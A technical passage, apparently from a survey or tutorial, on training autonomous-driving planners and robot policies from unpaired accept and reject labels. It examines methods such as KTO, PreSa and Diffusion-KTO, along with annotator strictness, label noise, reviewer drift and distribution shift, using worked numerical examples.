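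Engineers can filter out some wrongly blamed samples before training. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which trains driving planners on expert takeovers, drops samples from before a takeover if the road user responsible wasn't yet in the planner's input. During a lane change, for example, the car that later causes the collision may still be out of view. The method keeps samples from after the takeover as examples of recovery. The same filter would suit reject labels, because a planner can't learn to avoid a car that isn't in its input.

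Another option is to learn how promising each step was. Cloning only successes discards the useful parts of failed attempts, so *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (2026) trains a robot policy on both. The policy predicts its chance of success alongside each short run of actions. Better actions get more weight in training, but the success predictions are learned from all the data equally, because weighting them the same way would give failures too little weight and make the policy overconfident. This method outperformed imitation on five real two-armed tasks, though it needs enough recorded outcomes to learn the predictions.

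### Safety labels as a constraint

A planner that only avoids rejects may do very little, so PreSa also uses comparisons of how well two segments performed the task. It minimises the pairwise loss of Hejna and colleagues subject to a condition on the safety labels:

$$\min_\pi\; L_{\mathrm{pair}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\sigma\big(\pm\beta(R(\tau)-z_0)\big)\ge\delta,$$

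with a plus sign for accepts and a minus sign for rejects. The quantity on the left can be read as the probability that the policy's own score classifies a segment correctly. To enforce the condition, training adds the shortfall to the loss, multiplied by a number $\nu$. While the shortfall remains, $\nu$ grows and the safety labels gain influence. Once the policy meets the condition, $\nu$ shrinks and the comparisons take over. The class weights go into the safety term as before.

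A $\delta$ of 0.95 means that the policy's scores agree well with the labels on logged segments on average, though they can still be badly wrong on some segments. It doesn't mean that the policy will drive safely 95% of the time. The paper also proves a bound for new segments, but only for ones from the same distribution as the log. If similar behaviour has both accepts and rejects, no policy may be able to reach 0.95, and $\nu$ would then keep growing until safety far outweighs the task in training.

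Collecting the comparisons takes extra work, because an operating log rarely has any. They are easier to collect than DPO's pairs because the regret model allows the two segments to start from different states, so a reviewer can compare clips from different days.

### Pushing away from a point

For continuous actions, PreSa assumes that the policy is a Gaussian with fixed variance. The policy network outputs a mean action $\mu(s)$, and the probability density falls off around it in a bell curve:

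$$\log\pi(a|s)=-\frac{\|a-\mu(s)\|^2}{2\varsigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

The constant depends only on the spread $\varsigma$, so it cancels in the log-ratio. Gong and colleagues also drop the factor $1/2\varsigma^2$, which $\beta$ can absorb. The implied reward becomes a difference of squared distances,

$$r(s,a)=\|a-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\|^2-\|a-\mu(s)\|^2,$$

which is positive if the new policy's mean is closer to the logged action than the reference policy's was. An accept pulls the mean towards the logged action, so it gives a target. A reject pushes the mean directly away from the logged action, along the line through wherever the mean happens to be. This is the problem that Beck and colleagues found in their steering loss, which could push the policy away from the good angle as well as the bad one.

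The logistic curve at least limits the damage. For a one-step reject with $\beta=1$, $z_0=0$ and a reference mean one unit from the rejected action, the push on the mean starts at 0.50, then falls to 0.18 at a distance of two units and 0.002 at three. Without the curve, the push would grow from 2 to 4 to 6 over the same distances. But if the actions run from −1 to 1, the distance can't exceed two units, and a single reject could push the mean to the edge of the range before the curve flattens.

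If the policy's mean is exactly the rejected action, the push away from that action is zero, because the density is flat at its peak. PreSa clones its reference policy from all the segments, good and bad, so it copies most exactly the mistakes that the old system made every time, and the rejects of those mistakes push least at the start of training.

A policy that outputs a single bell curve over actions can't represent "left or right but never the middle". Suppose a van is parked in the lane, and the log contains equal numbers of accepted passes on the left, at −1, and on the right, at +1, plus some rejects for driving straight at the van, at 0. If the policy's mean is at 0, the accepts pull it equally in both directions and the rejects don't push it at all. The mean will stay there unless the rejects outweigh all the accepts together, and even then the labels don't determine which side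 it moves to.

The loss can also fail to determine a single best policy when the policy chooses from a list of actions. Hejna and colleagues give the example of one state with three actions, where people have compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. A policy that gives the three actions probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has the same loss as one that gives them 10%, 10% and 80%, although nobody has judged the third action. They fix this by giving the dispreferred segment less weight, so that raising the probability of both logged actions lowers the loss.

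### PreSa's results

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on DSRL, a benchmark of 38 simulated control tasks in three suites. In SafetyGym and BulletGym, robots must reach goals, circle or run without hitting things or going too fast, and in MetaDrive, cars drive in traffic. In the main experiments, a program generated all the labels. It picked 10,000 pairs of segments, marked the one with more reward as preferred, and marked a segment as unsafe if its cost exceeded its share of the limit for the whole run.

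All the methods in the table below learned from this feedback. "Safe-RLHF" first learns separate models of reward and cost, then trains a policy on them. Each cell gives the normalised reward, then the normalised cost. A cost of 1 or less counts as safe. The paper's main comparison covers 17 tasks, and its appendix covers all 38.

| Tasks | PreSa | Safe-RLHF | Cloning safe segments | One merged label |
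|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym, 10 selected | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.24 / 1.50 | 0.28 / 1.20 | 0.10 / 0.82 |
| SafetyGym, all 21 | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.38 / 1.34 | 0.03 / 1.22 |
| BulletGym, 4 selected | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 1.71 | 0.39 / 2.42 | 0.06 / 1.70 |
| BulletGym, all 8 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.53 / 2.11 | 0.23 / 1.27 |
| MetaDrive, 3 selected | 0.27 / 0.44 | 0.39 / 1.28 | 0.08 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.22 |
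| MetaDrive, all 9 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.09 |

PreSa stayed within the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, while cloning the safe segments did so on 21. PreSa's average cost across all of SafetyGym was over the limit, which the results on the selected tasks don't show. A simpler baseline, which cloned only the complete runs that had stayed within the limit, also kept 31 tasks safe. It earned more reward than PreSa on SafetyGym and BulletGym and less on MetaDrive. Gong and colleagues class this baseline as having access to the true costs, but it uses them only to sort runs into safe and unsafe, which a reviewer could do by hand.

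The merged label matters most for anyone with an ordinary log. A segment counted as an accept if it was safe and won its comparison, and as a reject otherwise. The policy learned from these labels through the safety loss alone. On the selected tasks it earned average rewards of 0.10, 0.06 and about zero. In MetaDrive the cost was also close to zero, as we'd expect when a car barely moves. Gong and colleagues explain that many accepts went to safe segments with low reward that had only just beaten a worse one.

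A driver's takeover also combines quality and safety in one label. The log contains the same reject whether the car was about to hit someone or was driving too slowly behind a bus, and the two cases need opposite corrections. Still, the baseline is harsher than a real accept label, because a good segment became a reject if it lost to a slightly better one.

In the appendix, when Gong and colleagues flipped 10% of the safety labels at random, the merged-label policy improved on all four tasks they tested. Its reward on a task where a drone flies in circles rose from −0.23 to 0.51. Wrong labels shouldn't help, so the original runs may have been unstable or badly tuned, and merging may be less harmful than the averages suggest.

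PreSa tolerated wrong labels fairly well. On the same four tasks, it stayed within the cost limit on all four with 10% of the safety labels flipped, on three with 20% and on two with 30%. It never exceeded the limit with up to 30% of the comparisons flipped, though its reward on the drone-circling task fell from 0.54 to 0.18. The paper's figures don't quite support its conclusion that PreSa beat the baselines at every noise level. On a task where the drone flies along a course, training on the merged label with flipped safety labels gave rewards of 0.24 to 0.26, compared with 0.14 or 0.15 for PreSa, all within the cost limit.

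On BulletGym, removing the reference point from the loss raised the average cost from 0.81 to 1.93. Removing the class weights, tested on four of those tasks, raised it from 0.29 to 3.72 and left almost no reward. The best class weights gave the rejects ten times the total weight of the accepts, which is far outside the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest for KTO but in line with their exception for safety. Longer segments did not raise the average cost. On the seven tasks with results for every length, it was 1.05 with 32-step segments, 0.91 with 64 steps and 0.90 with 128.

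PreSa seems more sensitive to its settings than Gong and colleagues claim. On BulletGym, they varied four settings one at a time, and all 13 alternative values they tried took the average cost over the limit. An engineer can't find the right values from the log alone, because measuring the cost requires running the policy.

A small trial in a simple driving simulator also used human labels. In three separate sessions, people judged which of two segments did the task better, whether each was safe, and which was better overall. Other policies learned either from the overall comparisons alone, using the method of Hejna and colleagues, or through Safe-RLHF. Human evaluators then judged the resulting drives without knowing which method had produced them.

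| Share of drives judged safe | PreSa | Overall comparisons only | Safe-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 87% | 80% | 70% |
| U-turn | 83% | 73% | 55% |

The test used 10 drives per method for each of three training runs. If that means 30 drives per task, PreSa's lead over the overall comparisons is two drives at the intersection and three at the U-turn, which could easily be chance. The trial also had no policy trained on accept and reject labels alone. About one in seven PreSa drives was unsafe, so neither policy was close to ready for the road.

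### Weighting robot actions by their error

Some robot policies convert continuous actions into choices from a fixed list. OpenVLA, the model that Xia and colleagues trained, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs each arm movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model outputs text. Each token stands for a small range of values. This supplies the probabilities that KTO needs, but the loss no longer takes distance into account. If the right token is number 100, the loss treats 101 and 200 alike as wrong tokens, even though 101 is nearly perfect and 200 might send the arm into the table.

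Xia and colleagues' method, Action Preference Optimization (HAPO in an earlier version), puts the distance back through the class weights. For each example it converts the policy's predicted tokens into a movement and measures the error $l_i$ against the logged movement. Dividing by the total error in the batch gives $w_i=l_i/\sum_j l_j$, and the weights are

$$\lambda_D=1-e^{-\beta_D w_i},\qquad \lambda_U=e^{-\beta_U w_i}.$$

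An accept gets more weight the farther the policy's prediction is from the logged action, and a reject gets more weight the closer it is. If both constants are 4, an example with 5% of the batch's error gets a weight of 0.18 as an accept and 0.82 as a reject. An example with 40% of the error gets 0.80 as an accept and 0.20 as a reject.

The weights therefore give the most influence to rejects of mistakes the policy is still making, which PreSa's Gaussian barely pushes the policy away from. For accepts, the weights counteract KTO's curve, which reduces the influence of examples the policy fits badly. Counteracting it makes sense if the badly fitted accepts are human corrections, but it would also amplify incorrect accept labels. Neither weight controls where a rejected token's probability goes, so it may go to the neighbouring token, which moves the arm almost identically.

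As described earlier, the ten steps before each human intervention are labeled as rejects and everything else as accepts. Since corrections and failures are rare, each training batch contains a fixed 50% expert actions, 25% human corrections and 25% rejected actions. Xia and colleagues also ignore rejects on the token that opens or closes the gripper, because the gripper usually stays in one state throughout a failed reach and a reject on "closed" would teach the robot to let go.

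They collected 50 trajectories with interventions for each of four simulated tasks and tested each policy 50 times per task.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% |
| Cloning everything, including corrections | 39.0% |
| Cloning with extra weight on corrections | 39.5% |
| DPO with noise pairs | 37.0% |
| KTO | 43.5% |
| Action Preference Optimization | 48.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement over KTO came from a coffee-making task, where success rose from 48% to 60%, or six more successes in 50 trials. The methods tied on two of the other three tasks. This is weak evidence that the error weights help.

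The evidence that a reference policy prevents forgetting is somewhat better. Xia and colleagues changed the position, background or texture of objects in three of the tasks and trained on a few interventions from the changed versions. They then tested on the original versions, where the starting policy had averaged 39.3%. The two cloning methods fell to 30.7% and 28%, KTO stayed at 39.3%, and the full method reached 45.3%.

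On the real robot's peg task, each condition had 20 trials, and the comparison included the before-and-after pairs described earlier.

| Condition | Starting policy | Cloning everything | Before-and-after pairs | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 65% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Peg moved | 25% | 10% | 40% | 55% |
| New background | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| New texture | 25% | 25% | 45% | 55% |

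Over all 80 trials, the full method succeeded 45 times and the starting policy 25, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The method using before-and-after pairs succeeded 36 times, and chance could explain the gap between it and the full method. Xia and colleagues did not run KTO on the real robot, so these trials can't separate the effect of the new weights from that of KTO. The full method also improved a second token-based model, π0-FAST, but they leave policies that don't use tokens to future work.

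### Planners that generate actions from noise

A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an action or a path remains. It can represent both ways around a parked van, because different starting noise can lead to different sides. But many sequences of steps can end in the same path, so calculating the path's probability means summing over all of them, which requires far too much computation during training.

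Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, got round this for image generators with a method called Diffusion-KTO, which applies KTO's curve to one noise-removing step at a time. Each step is roughly a Gaussian, so its log-probability again comes down to a squared distance. In a robot version, training takes a logged action, adds random noise $\epsilon$, and has both the new and the reference network predict that noise. The implied reward is then, up to a scale factor,

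$$r\approx\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\pi}\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\epsilon_{\pi}$ are the two predictions. An accept trains the new network to predict the noise better than the reference network does, and a reject trains it to predict worse. There are many ways to predict worse, so a reject still gives no target. One label now also covers every noise-removing step as well as every step in time.

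Li and colleagues trained on about 238,000 accepted and 691,000 rejected images, drawing accepts 80% of the time because there were fewer of them. Human judges preferred the results to those of a diffusion version of DPO 69% of the time. A toy experiment with points on a plane may be more relevant to control. With the $\log\sigma$ curve, the model avoided the rejected region so strongly that it left the accepted region too. With a curve that bends the other way, the model behaved much like one trained to clone the accepts and tolerated some rejected points. The logistic curve gave results between these two. *Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how to minimise the original KTO loss for a diffusion model instead of this step-by-step version.

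In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) applied Diffusion-KTO to real robot arms that fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. For each of nine tasks, they used 60 demonstrations of the wanted folding style as accepts and 60 of a different style as rejects. They also tried a variant, RKO, that gives more weight to accepts and rejects whose camera images look alike. This is sensible for logs without pairs, because it concentrates training on cases where similar situations got different labels.

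Each policy had 10 runs per task, scored from 0 to 1 for correct picks and places. The average scores over the nine tasks were 0.56 for cloning the wanted style, 0.55 for DPO, 0.61 for a version of DPO that matches similar images, 0.66 for KTO and 0.69 for RKO. The standard deviations between runs were mostly 0.2 to 0.4, so the 0.03 difference between KTO and RKO is weak evidence that RKO is better.

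KTO's lead over cloning is more convincing, but the labels may not explain all of it. The KTO policies started from a reference policy trained on 100 demonstrations with the same garment, while the cloned policies started from a different folding task. The rejects were also competent demonstrations in an unwanted style, which are cleaner than the ten steps before a takeover. The paper's printed reward formula has the two errors the other way round, which would train the robot away from the accepted demonstrations. This is probably a misprint, so the sign of the reward needs checking before the method is copied.

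Many newer robot policies use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise to an action along a straight line. *FlowPRO* (2026) handles these policies similarly, using the network's error in predicting that velocity in place of the negative log-probability. This is an approximation, and an engineer who distrusts it can leave the policy unchanged and train a scorer instead.

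*PreferenceFlow* (2026) uses human interventions to train a scorer to score the human's actions above the robot's from the same starting point. While the frozen policy turns noise into an action, the scorer's gradient steers it towards higher scores. No step requires the probability of an action. The gradient also shows which way to change an action, which a reject label does not. However, that direction comes from the human corrections and is only as good as the scorer's estimates for actions between those in its training data.

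## When annotators disagree or change their standards

The losses described so far assume that all annotators share one threshold of acceptability, that this threshold stays the same over time, and that mistakes are equally likely in every state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds a similar assumption in standard preference models, although real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A strict annotator rejects more of everything, which affects single labels but mostly cancels out when the annotator compares two actions, much as the difficulty of the scene does.

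### How many accepts a decision needs

As the label counts in scene A showed, KTO reinforces a decision only if its acceptance rate is above a threshold of $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. Equal weights set the threshold at 50%, which makes training a majority vote. Weights that exactly balance the classes set it at the log's average acceptance rate, so it depends on what else is in the log. For example, in *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether short stretches of human driving were reasonable in context. The annotators judged 15.3% of 33,577 two-second windows to be failures, so balanced weights would set the threshold at 84.7%. In the test set, 23.3% were failures, which would give a threshold of 76.7%. KTO would therefore reinforce a manoeuvre with an 80% acceptance rate if the weights were balanced on the test set, but not if they were balanced on the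 33,577 windows, even if no annotator's standards had changed.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts a certain motorway merge 90% of the time and a strict one accepts it 30% of the time. If they share the reviewing equally, the logged acceptance rate is 60%, and KTO with equal weights reinforces the merge. If the strict reviewer does 80% of the work, the rate is 42%, and KTO suppresses the merge, so the car's behaviour depends on how the reviewing is divided. The loss of Jung and colleagues would react less sharply, with its target, the log-odds of acceptance, moving from 0.41 to −0.32.

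*Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) measured how much raters can vary in strictness. Five raters who knew Tesla's Autopilot watched 20 clips of people behind the wheel while the car drove itself. They scored each two-second segment from 1 to 5 for the person's readiness to take over. Although they judged the drivers rather than the driving, they had to apply their own standards to short clips, as annotators of logged decisions do. One rater rarely gave more than 3, while another mostly gave 3 to 5. If engineers had counted only scores above 3 as accepts, the strict rater would have rejected nearly everything.

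Deo and Trivedi measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the clips themselves. It was 0.415 for exact scores and 0.584 after setting aside each rater's overall strictness. These figures imply that strictness accounted for about 29% of the variation and other disagreement for about 30%. They then took each score's percentile among that rater's own scores and replaced the score with the one at the same percentile of everyone's ratings. This raised the correlation for exact scores to 0.582, removing nearly all the effect of strictness but not the other disagreement.

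Percentiles don't help much with accept and reject labels, which have only two values. With KTO, engineers can instead set class weights separately for each reviewer, so that the reviewer's labels reinforce a decision when they accept it more often than their own average. Suppose the strict reviewer accepts 20% of all decisions but accepts the merge 30% of the time, while the lenient reviewer accepts 80% of all decisions and the merge 90% of the time. Both sets of labels then reinforce the merge, regardless of which reviewer labels more decisions.

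This correction assumes that the reviewers see similar scenes. A reviewer who is always assigned roadworks scenes will look strict, and correcting for that would give too little weight to valid rejects of bad driving at roadworks. The correction also turns an absolute standard into a relative one, so rejects for clear violations, such as running a red light, should probably keep a fixed weight.

### Mistakes in the labels

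Suppose a safety team sets the bar at 80%, and careful reviewers would accept a manoeuvre 85% of the time. If random slips flip 10% of the labels, the logged acceptance rate is $0.9\times85\%+0.1\times15\%=78\%$, and training suppresses a manoeuvre that met the standard. With a 50% bar and enough labels, the same slips would never move a decision to the wrong side. They would also do no harm if the 80% bar came from balancing the classes, because they would lower the log's average acceptance rate, and with it the bar, from 80% to 74%, which is below the manoeuvre's 78%.

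Reviewers' mistakes do more harm when the error rate depends on the state. Suppose reviewers should accept a certain overtaking manoeuvre 40% of the time, day or night. In daylight they miss 5% of the faults, so the log shows a 43% acceptance rate. At night they miss 40% of the faults, and the logged rate rises to 64%. If accepts and rejects are weighted equally, KTO would train the car to avoid the manoeuvre by day and use it at night.

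If engineers know the error rates, they can move the bar to compensate:

| Intended bar | Bar to use with 10% random flips | Bar to use if reviewers miss 40% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 74% | 88% |
| 95% | 86% | 97% |

Pairs offer some protection that single labels don't against one-sided mistakes. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with pairs, a loss for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is constant ranks reward functions in the same order on noisy labels as on clean ones, even if the mistakes are one-sided. For KTO's logistic curve, this sum is constant when the class weights are equal.

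The proof relies on swapping the two items in a pair, which reverses the label. Suppose the first item is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators mislabel half of the other 20% and none of the rest. After the items are randomly swapped, the error rate is 10% whichever item is better, so the mistakes are no longer one-sided. A single label has no second item to swap, so mistakes such as faults missed at night remain one-sided.

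### Labels that KTO learns to ignore

Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in the way KTO's curve flattens far from the reference point. If an accepted decision has a very negative implied reward, the label may well be a mistake, and KTO avoids fitting it.

The loss does not distinguish correct labels from mistaken ones. A label loses its effect when other labels move the policy away from it. This can happen to a mistaken label among many correct ones, but also to a correct reject for a rare hazard.

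Suppose a log contains 100 cases of a car passing a parked van, with 98 accepts and 2 rejects. In the two rejected cases, a child was half hidden behind the van, but the network hasn't learned to detect the child and treats all 100 states alike. Once the implied reward of passing is 4 above the reference point, with $\beta=1$ and equal weights, each label's gradient is only 7% of its starting size, so training does little to teach the network what was different about the two rejects. With the logistic loss, each reject's gradient would be about 55 times as large as each accept's at that point, which would push the network strongly toward detecting the child. But the gradients would be just as large if the two rejects were a tired reviewer's mistakes.

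There is some evidence that giving less weight to suspicious examples helps. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes a method that does this for preference pairs whose ranking changes easily when the policy changes slightly. On a language-model dataset with deliberately flipped labels, the method predicted preferences better than losses designed for noisy labels, whether the flips were random or depended on response length.

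However, flipping labels on purpose makes mistakes more common among the suspicious examples than they might be in a driving log. Average accuracy would also barely change if the model forgot a rare hazard. The test by Gong and colleagues, in which PreSa tolerated 10% random flips, shares the first weakness.

For safety, reviewing hard labels seems better than automatically ignoring them. After training, engineers can list the rejected decisions to which the policy still gives a much higher probability than the reference policy does, and ask someone to review them again. They can then delete the mistaken labels, give the correct rejects more weight and search the log for similar cases. Rejects are usually scarce, so the list should be short enough to check by hand.

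### When the majority is wrong

Ethayarajh and colleagues also compare KTO with DPO on contradictory preferences. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers action $a$ to action $b$ in some state, and the rest prefer $b$. The best DPO policy then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b|s)}.$$

If 60% of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ and the reference policy chooses $a$ 30% of the time, DPO with $\beta=1$ raises that to only 39%, so the minority's choice remains more likely. KTO with equal weights, trained on the same comparisons split into accepts and rejects, always makes the majority's choice more likely than the minority's.

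The difference is smaller at common settings. In the same example with $\beta=0.1$, a policy trained with DPO would choose $a$ 96% of the time. The minority's choice, $b$, would stay ahead only if the reference policy made it more than about 58 times as likely as $a$. The theorem also has little bearing on an unpaired log, where contradictory labels usually concern a single action and KTO with equal weights follows the majority label.

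Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that majority voting conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make people's preferences more uniform. In driving, the minority may also have seen something the majority missed. If one reviewer in five notices a cyclist in the mirror and rejects a lane change, an equally weighted vote still labels the lane change as accepted.

One reject outweighs four accepts only if the weight on rejects, $\lambda_U$, is more than four times the weight on accepts, $\lambda_D$. But then one habitually nervous reviewer could also suppress any manoeuvre. It is better to show the other four reviewers the reason for the reject and ask them to look again.

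### How far people agree

Few studies report how often people agree about whether a piece of driving was acceptable. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) had one author label all 1,166 pairs of driving paths in their test set. The author refined a written guideline while labelling, checked the labels against it and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. This should make the labels consistent, but it doesn't show whether other people would agree with them. Sun and colleagues later judged many of the remaining pairs ambiguous, such as those that compared creeping forward with staying put, and kept 862 for their own test.

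Song and colleagues' labels also suggest that some kinds of decision are easier to judge than others. When one path kept to the lane and the other made better progress, the annotator chose the human driver's path in 91.7% of pairs. When the paths differed only in progress, the annotator chose the human driver's path in 60.4% of pairs. Rejects for being too slow or too hasty may therefore be less reliable than rejects for poor positioning.

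*DriveDNA* (2026) reports a similar result. An auditor watched 240 one-minute driving clips and checked labels that a program had assigned, such as "hard braking". Excluding 12 unsure answers, the auditor agreed with 93.0% of the labels overall, but with only 84% of the labels for keeping a large gap to the car in front. When unsure answers are counted, the auditor confirmed 21 of the 30 large-gap labels.

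Agreement on other kinds of behaviour varies widely. In *STRIDE* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 66% of questions about simulated crowds. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students agreed 88.4% of the time when marking recordings of software agents operating a phone as successes or failures.

Raw agreement can be misleading when most labels are accepts. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by computing $(A-C)/(1-C)$, where $A$ is the observed agreement and $C$ is the agreement expected if both people labelled at random with their usual frequencies. For the phone recordings, $A$ is 88.4% and about 53% were successes, so $C$ is about 50% and kappa is about 0.77, which is fairly good. If two driving reviewers also agreed 88.4% of the time but each accepted 90% of decisions, $C$ would be 82% and kappa would be only 0.36.

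Another common statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and would give 0.86 for the same two reviewers. *AgentHabit* (2026) reports both statistics for people judging the habits of language-based agents, and the two are nearly equal there, at 0.61 and 0.62. When a log contains mostly accepts, a more useful measure is how often the second reviewer rejects a decision that the first has rejected, which is 42% for the two driving reviewers.

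### Collecting labels that engineers can check

Measuring disagreement between annotators requires several people to label the same decisions. For *PSI* (2021), between 9 and 24 licensed drivers annotated each video of a car meeting a pedestrian. *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (2023) describes using at least five annotators per video to offset individual driving habits, and running practice rounds to exclude people who misunderstood the task.

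A fleet can't do that for every label, but it can copy the design of Deo and Trivedi, who had all five raters score a shared set of 20 clips and two raters score each of the other 240. To limit fatigue, nobody rated more than 25 clips in a session. Each session began with one clip of an alert driver and one of a distracted driver to remind raters of the scale, and the researchers discarded those scores.

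Engineers should keep repeated labels separate instead of combining them into one verdict. If reviewers accept a manoeuvre 70% of the time and five of them vote independently on each example, the majority accepts it 84% of the time, enough to pass an 80% threshold. Checking a manoeuvre against a high threshold also takes many labels. An acceptance rate of 85% has a standard error of about 5 points with 50 independent labels and 2.5 points with 200, so a rare manoeuvre can easily fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance.

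Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions. In *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, annotators judged 1,908 items and briefly explained each judgment. They disagreed on 696, mainly because the definitions were ambiguous, not because the items were difficult. Requiring reviewers to write a reason, such as "too close to the cyclist" or "too slow", also helps engineers tell a safety reject from a matter of taste. Reviewers should be able to skip a decision when they are unsure, as the people who rated simulated robots for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) could.

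A scoring rubric can give annotators a shared threshold, but that threshold needs checking. Waymo's raters start from 10 points and deduct 2 for each safety, legal or reaction-time violation and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Xu and colleagues describe 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. A path with one safety violation and one legal violation would still score 6, unless the rater chose to deduct more for the combination. Anyone turning these scores into accept and reject labels should probably reject every path with a safety deduction, whatever its total.

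Statistical models can correct for some of the remaining differences. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) describes a model that learns how reliable annotators are in each context while it learns the reward. In driving, such a model might show that reviewers are less reliable at night, though it would need several reviewers to label the same decisions, or experts to label a few. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, grouped annotators with similar preferences and trained a separate reward model for each group, which improved results on a summarisation task. A car could reasonably use this method to offer passengers a gentle or brisk driving style, but it should not let them choose how closely it passes a cyclist.

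Most research on noisy feedback still deals with pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026) lists methods that soften the labels, give doubtful pairs less weight or estimate the probability that a label is reversed. It adds that some pairs are uninformative and shouldn't push the policy either way. Single labels can be uninformative too, since a needless takeover is not evidence about the decision before it. It's better to drop such a reject than to reverse it, which would create an equally unfounded accept.

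Standards can also drift, especially after a software release. Suppose reviewers accepted 70% of the old software's lane changes. By the same standard they would accept 80% of the new software's, but they have come to expect more and accept only 65%. If engineers combine both sets of labels and the threshold for reinforcing a behaviour is between 65% and 70% acceptance, training reinforces the old behaviour and suppresses the better one. Engineers can't detect this from the overall acceptance rate because the software and the standard changed together.

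To tell a change in the reviewers' standards from a change in the driving, engineers can keep a few hundred old clips and slip them into the review queue before and after each release, without telling the reviewers. The driving in these clips never changes, so any consistent shift comes from the reviewers. If a reviewer labels 200 of these clips twice and changes 40 labels, 30 from accept to reject and 10 the other way, the reviewer has almost certainly become stricter. Random inconsistency would split the changes about evenly, and 30 to 10 is over three standard deviations from an even split.

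If acceptance of the old clips has fallen from 80% to 70%, an 80% threshold for the earlier labels corresponds to roughly 70% for the later ones. Engineers can set separate class weights for each period to match. Balancing the classes within each period would also correct for the stricter standard, but it would cancel out any real improvement in the software.

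## When logged states differ from those met in deployment

A policy can still learn the wrong behavior from consistent labels if they come from the wrong mix of situations. People usually call this problem "distribution shift", but the term conflates three requirements, and a log can meet any two of them without meeting the third.

| Requirement | In symbols | A log that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts and rejects come from similar states | $p^+(s)\approx p^-(s)$ | Most accepts come from quiet junctions and most rejects from roadworks |
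| The log contains the actions the new policy will choose | $\mu(a\mid s)$ is not tiny where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is large | The old planner always waited at left turns, and the new one creeps forward |
| The new policy reaches states like the logged ones | $d_\pi(s)\approx d_\mu(s)$ | The new planner drives more slowly, so lorries overtake it far more often |

Here $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the distributions of states among accepted and rejected examples, $\mu$ is the logging policy, and $d_\pi(s)$ is how often policy $\pi$ meets state $s$.

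Before any training, engineers can compare the states in which decisions were accepted with those in which they were rejected. They can see which actions the new policy proposes by running it on logged states. Finding out which states it reaches is harder, because they have to let it drive, at least in a simulator.

### How a hard scene pushes probability out of the log

In the invented log, the accepts and rejects don't come from similar states, and KTO's rule for class weights doesn't reveal this. The log has 104 accepts and 96 rejects overall, so equal weights satisfy the rule that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. But scene A has 73 accepts and 27 rejects, while scene B has 31 accepts and 69 rejects.

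No decision in scene B reaches the 50% acceptance threshold, so KTO pushes all three down. At the start of training, the push on each decision is proportional to its logged share times $2p-1$, where $p$ is its acceptance rate. A softmax policy turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities that add to one. If each decision has its own logit, that logit changes by the decision's push minus its probability times the sum of all three pushes (−0.38).

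| Decision in scene B | Share | $p$ | Push | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.10 | +0.090 |
| edge past | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.12 | −0.006 |
| swerve | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.16 | −0.084 |
| mount the pavement (never logged) | 0 | none | 0 | $+0.38\,\varepsilon$ |

The ranking of the three logged decisions does not change, which is reassuring if the planner can choose only among those three. The last row adds a decision that nobody has taken or judged and that has a small probability $\varepsilon$ under the reference policy. Its logit still rises, because training on the labels lowers the logits of all the other decisions.

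In the first step, mounting the pavement becomes more likely relative to edging past and swerving, but not relative to stopping. Its absolute probability rises only if $\varepsilon$ is above about 5%, because below that the gain for "stop" outweighs it. Longer training is more worrying. With three decisions and the reference point fixed at zero, the policy with the lowest KTO loss in scene B always stops. When mounting the pavement is also an option, the policy with the lowest loss always does that, because it makes all three unpopular decisions less likely.

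In scene A, the pushes add to +0.46, so an unlogged decision becomes less likely. Training therefore keeps the policy close to familiar actions where the old system did well and lets it move away from them where the old system did badly, which is roughly the reverse of what a safety engineer would want.

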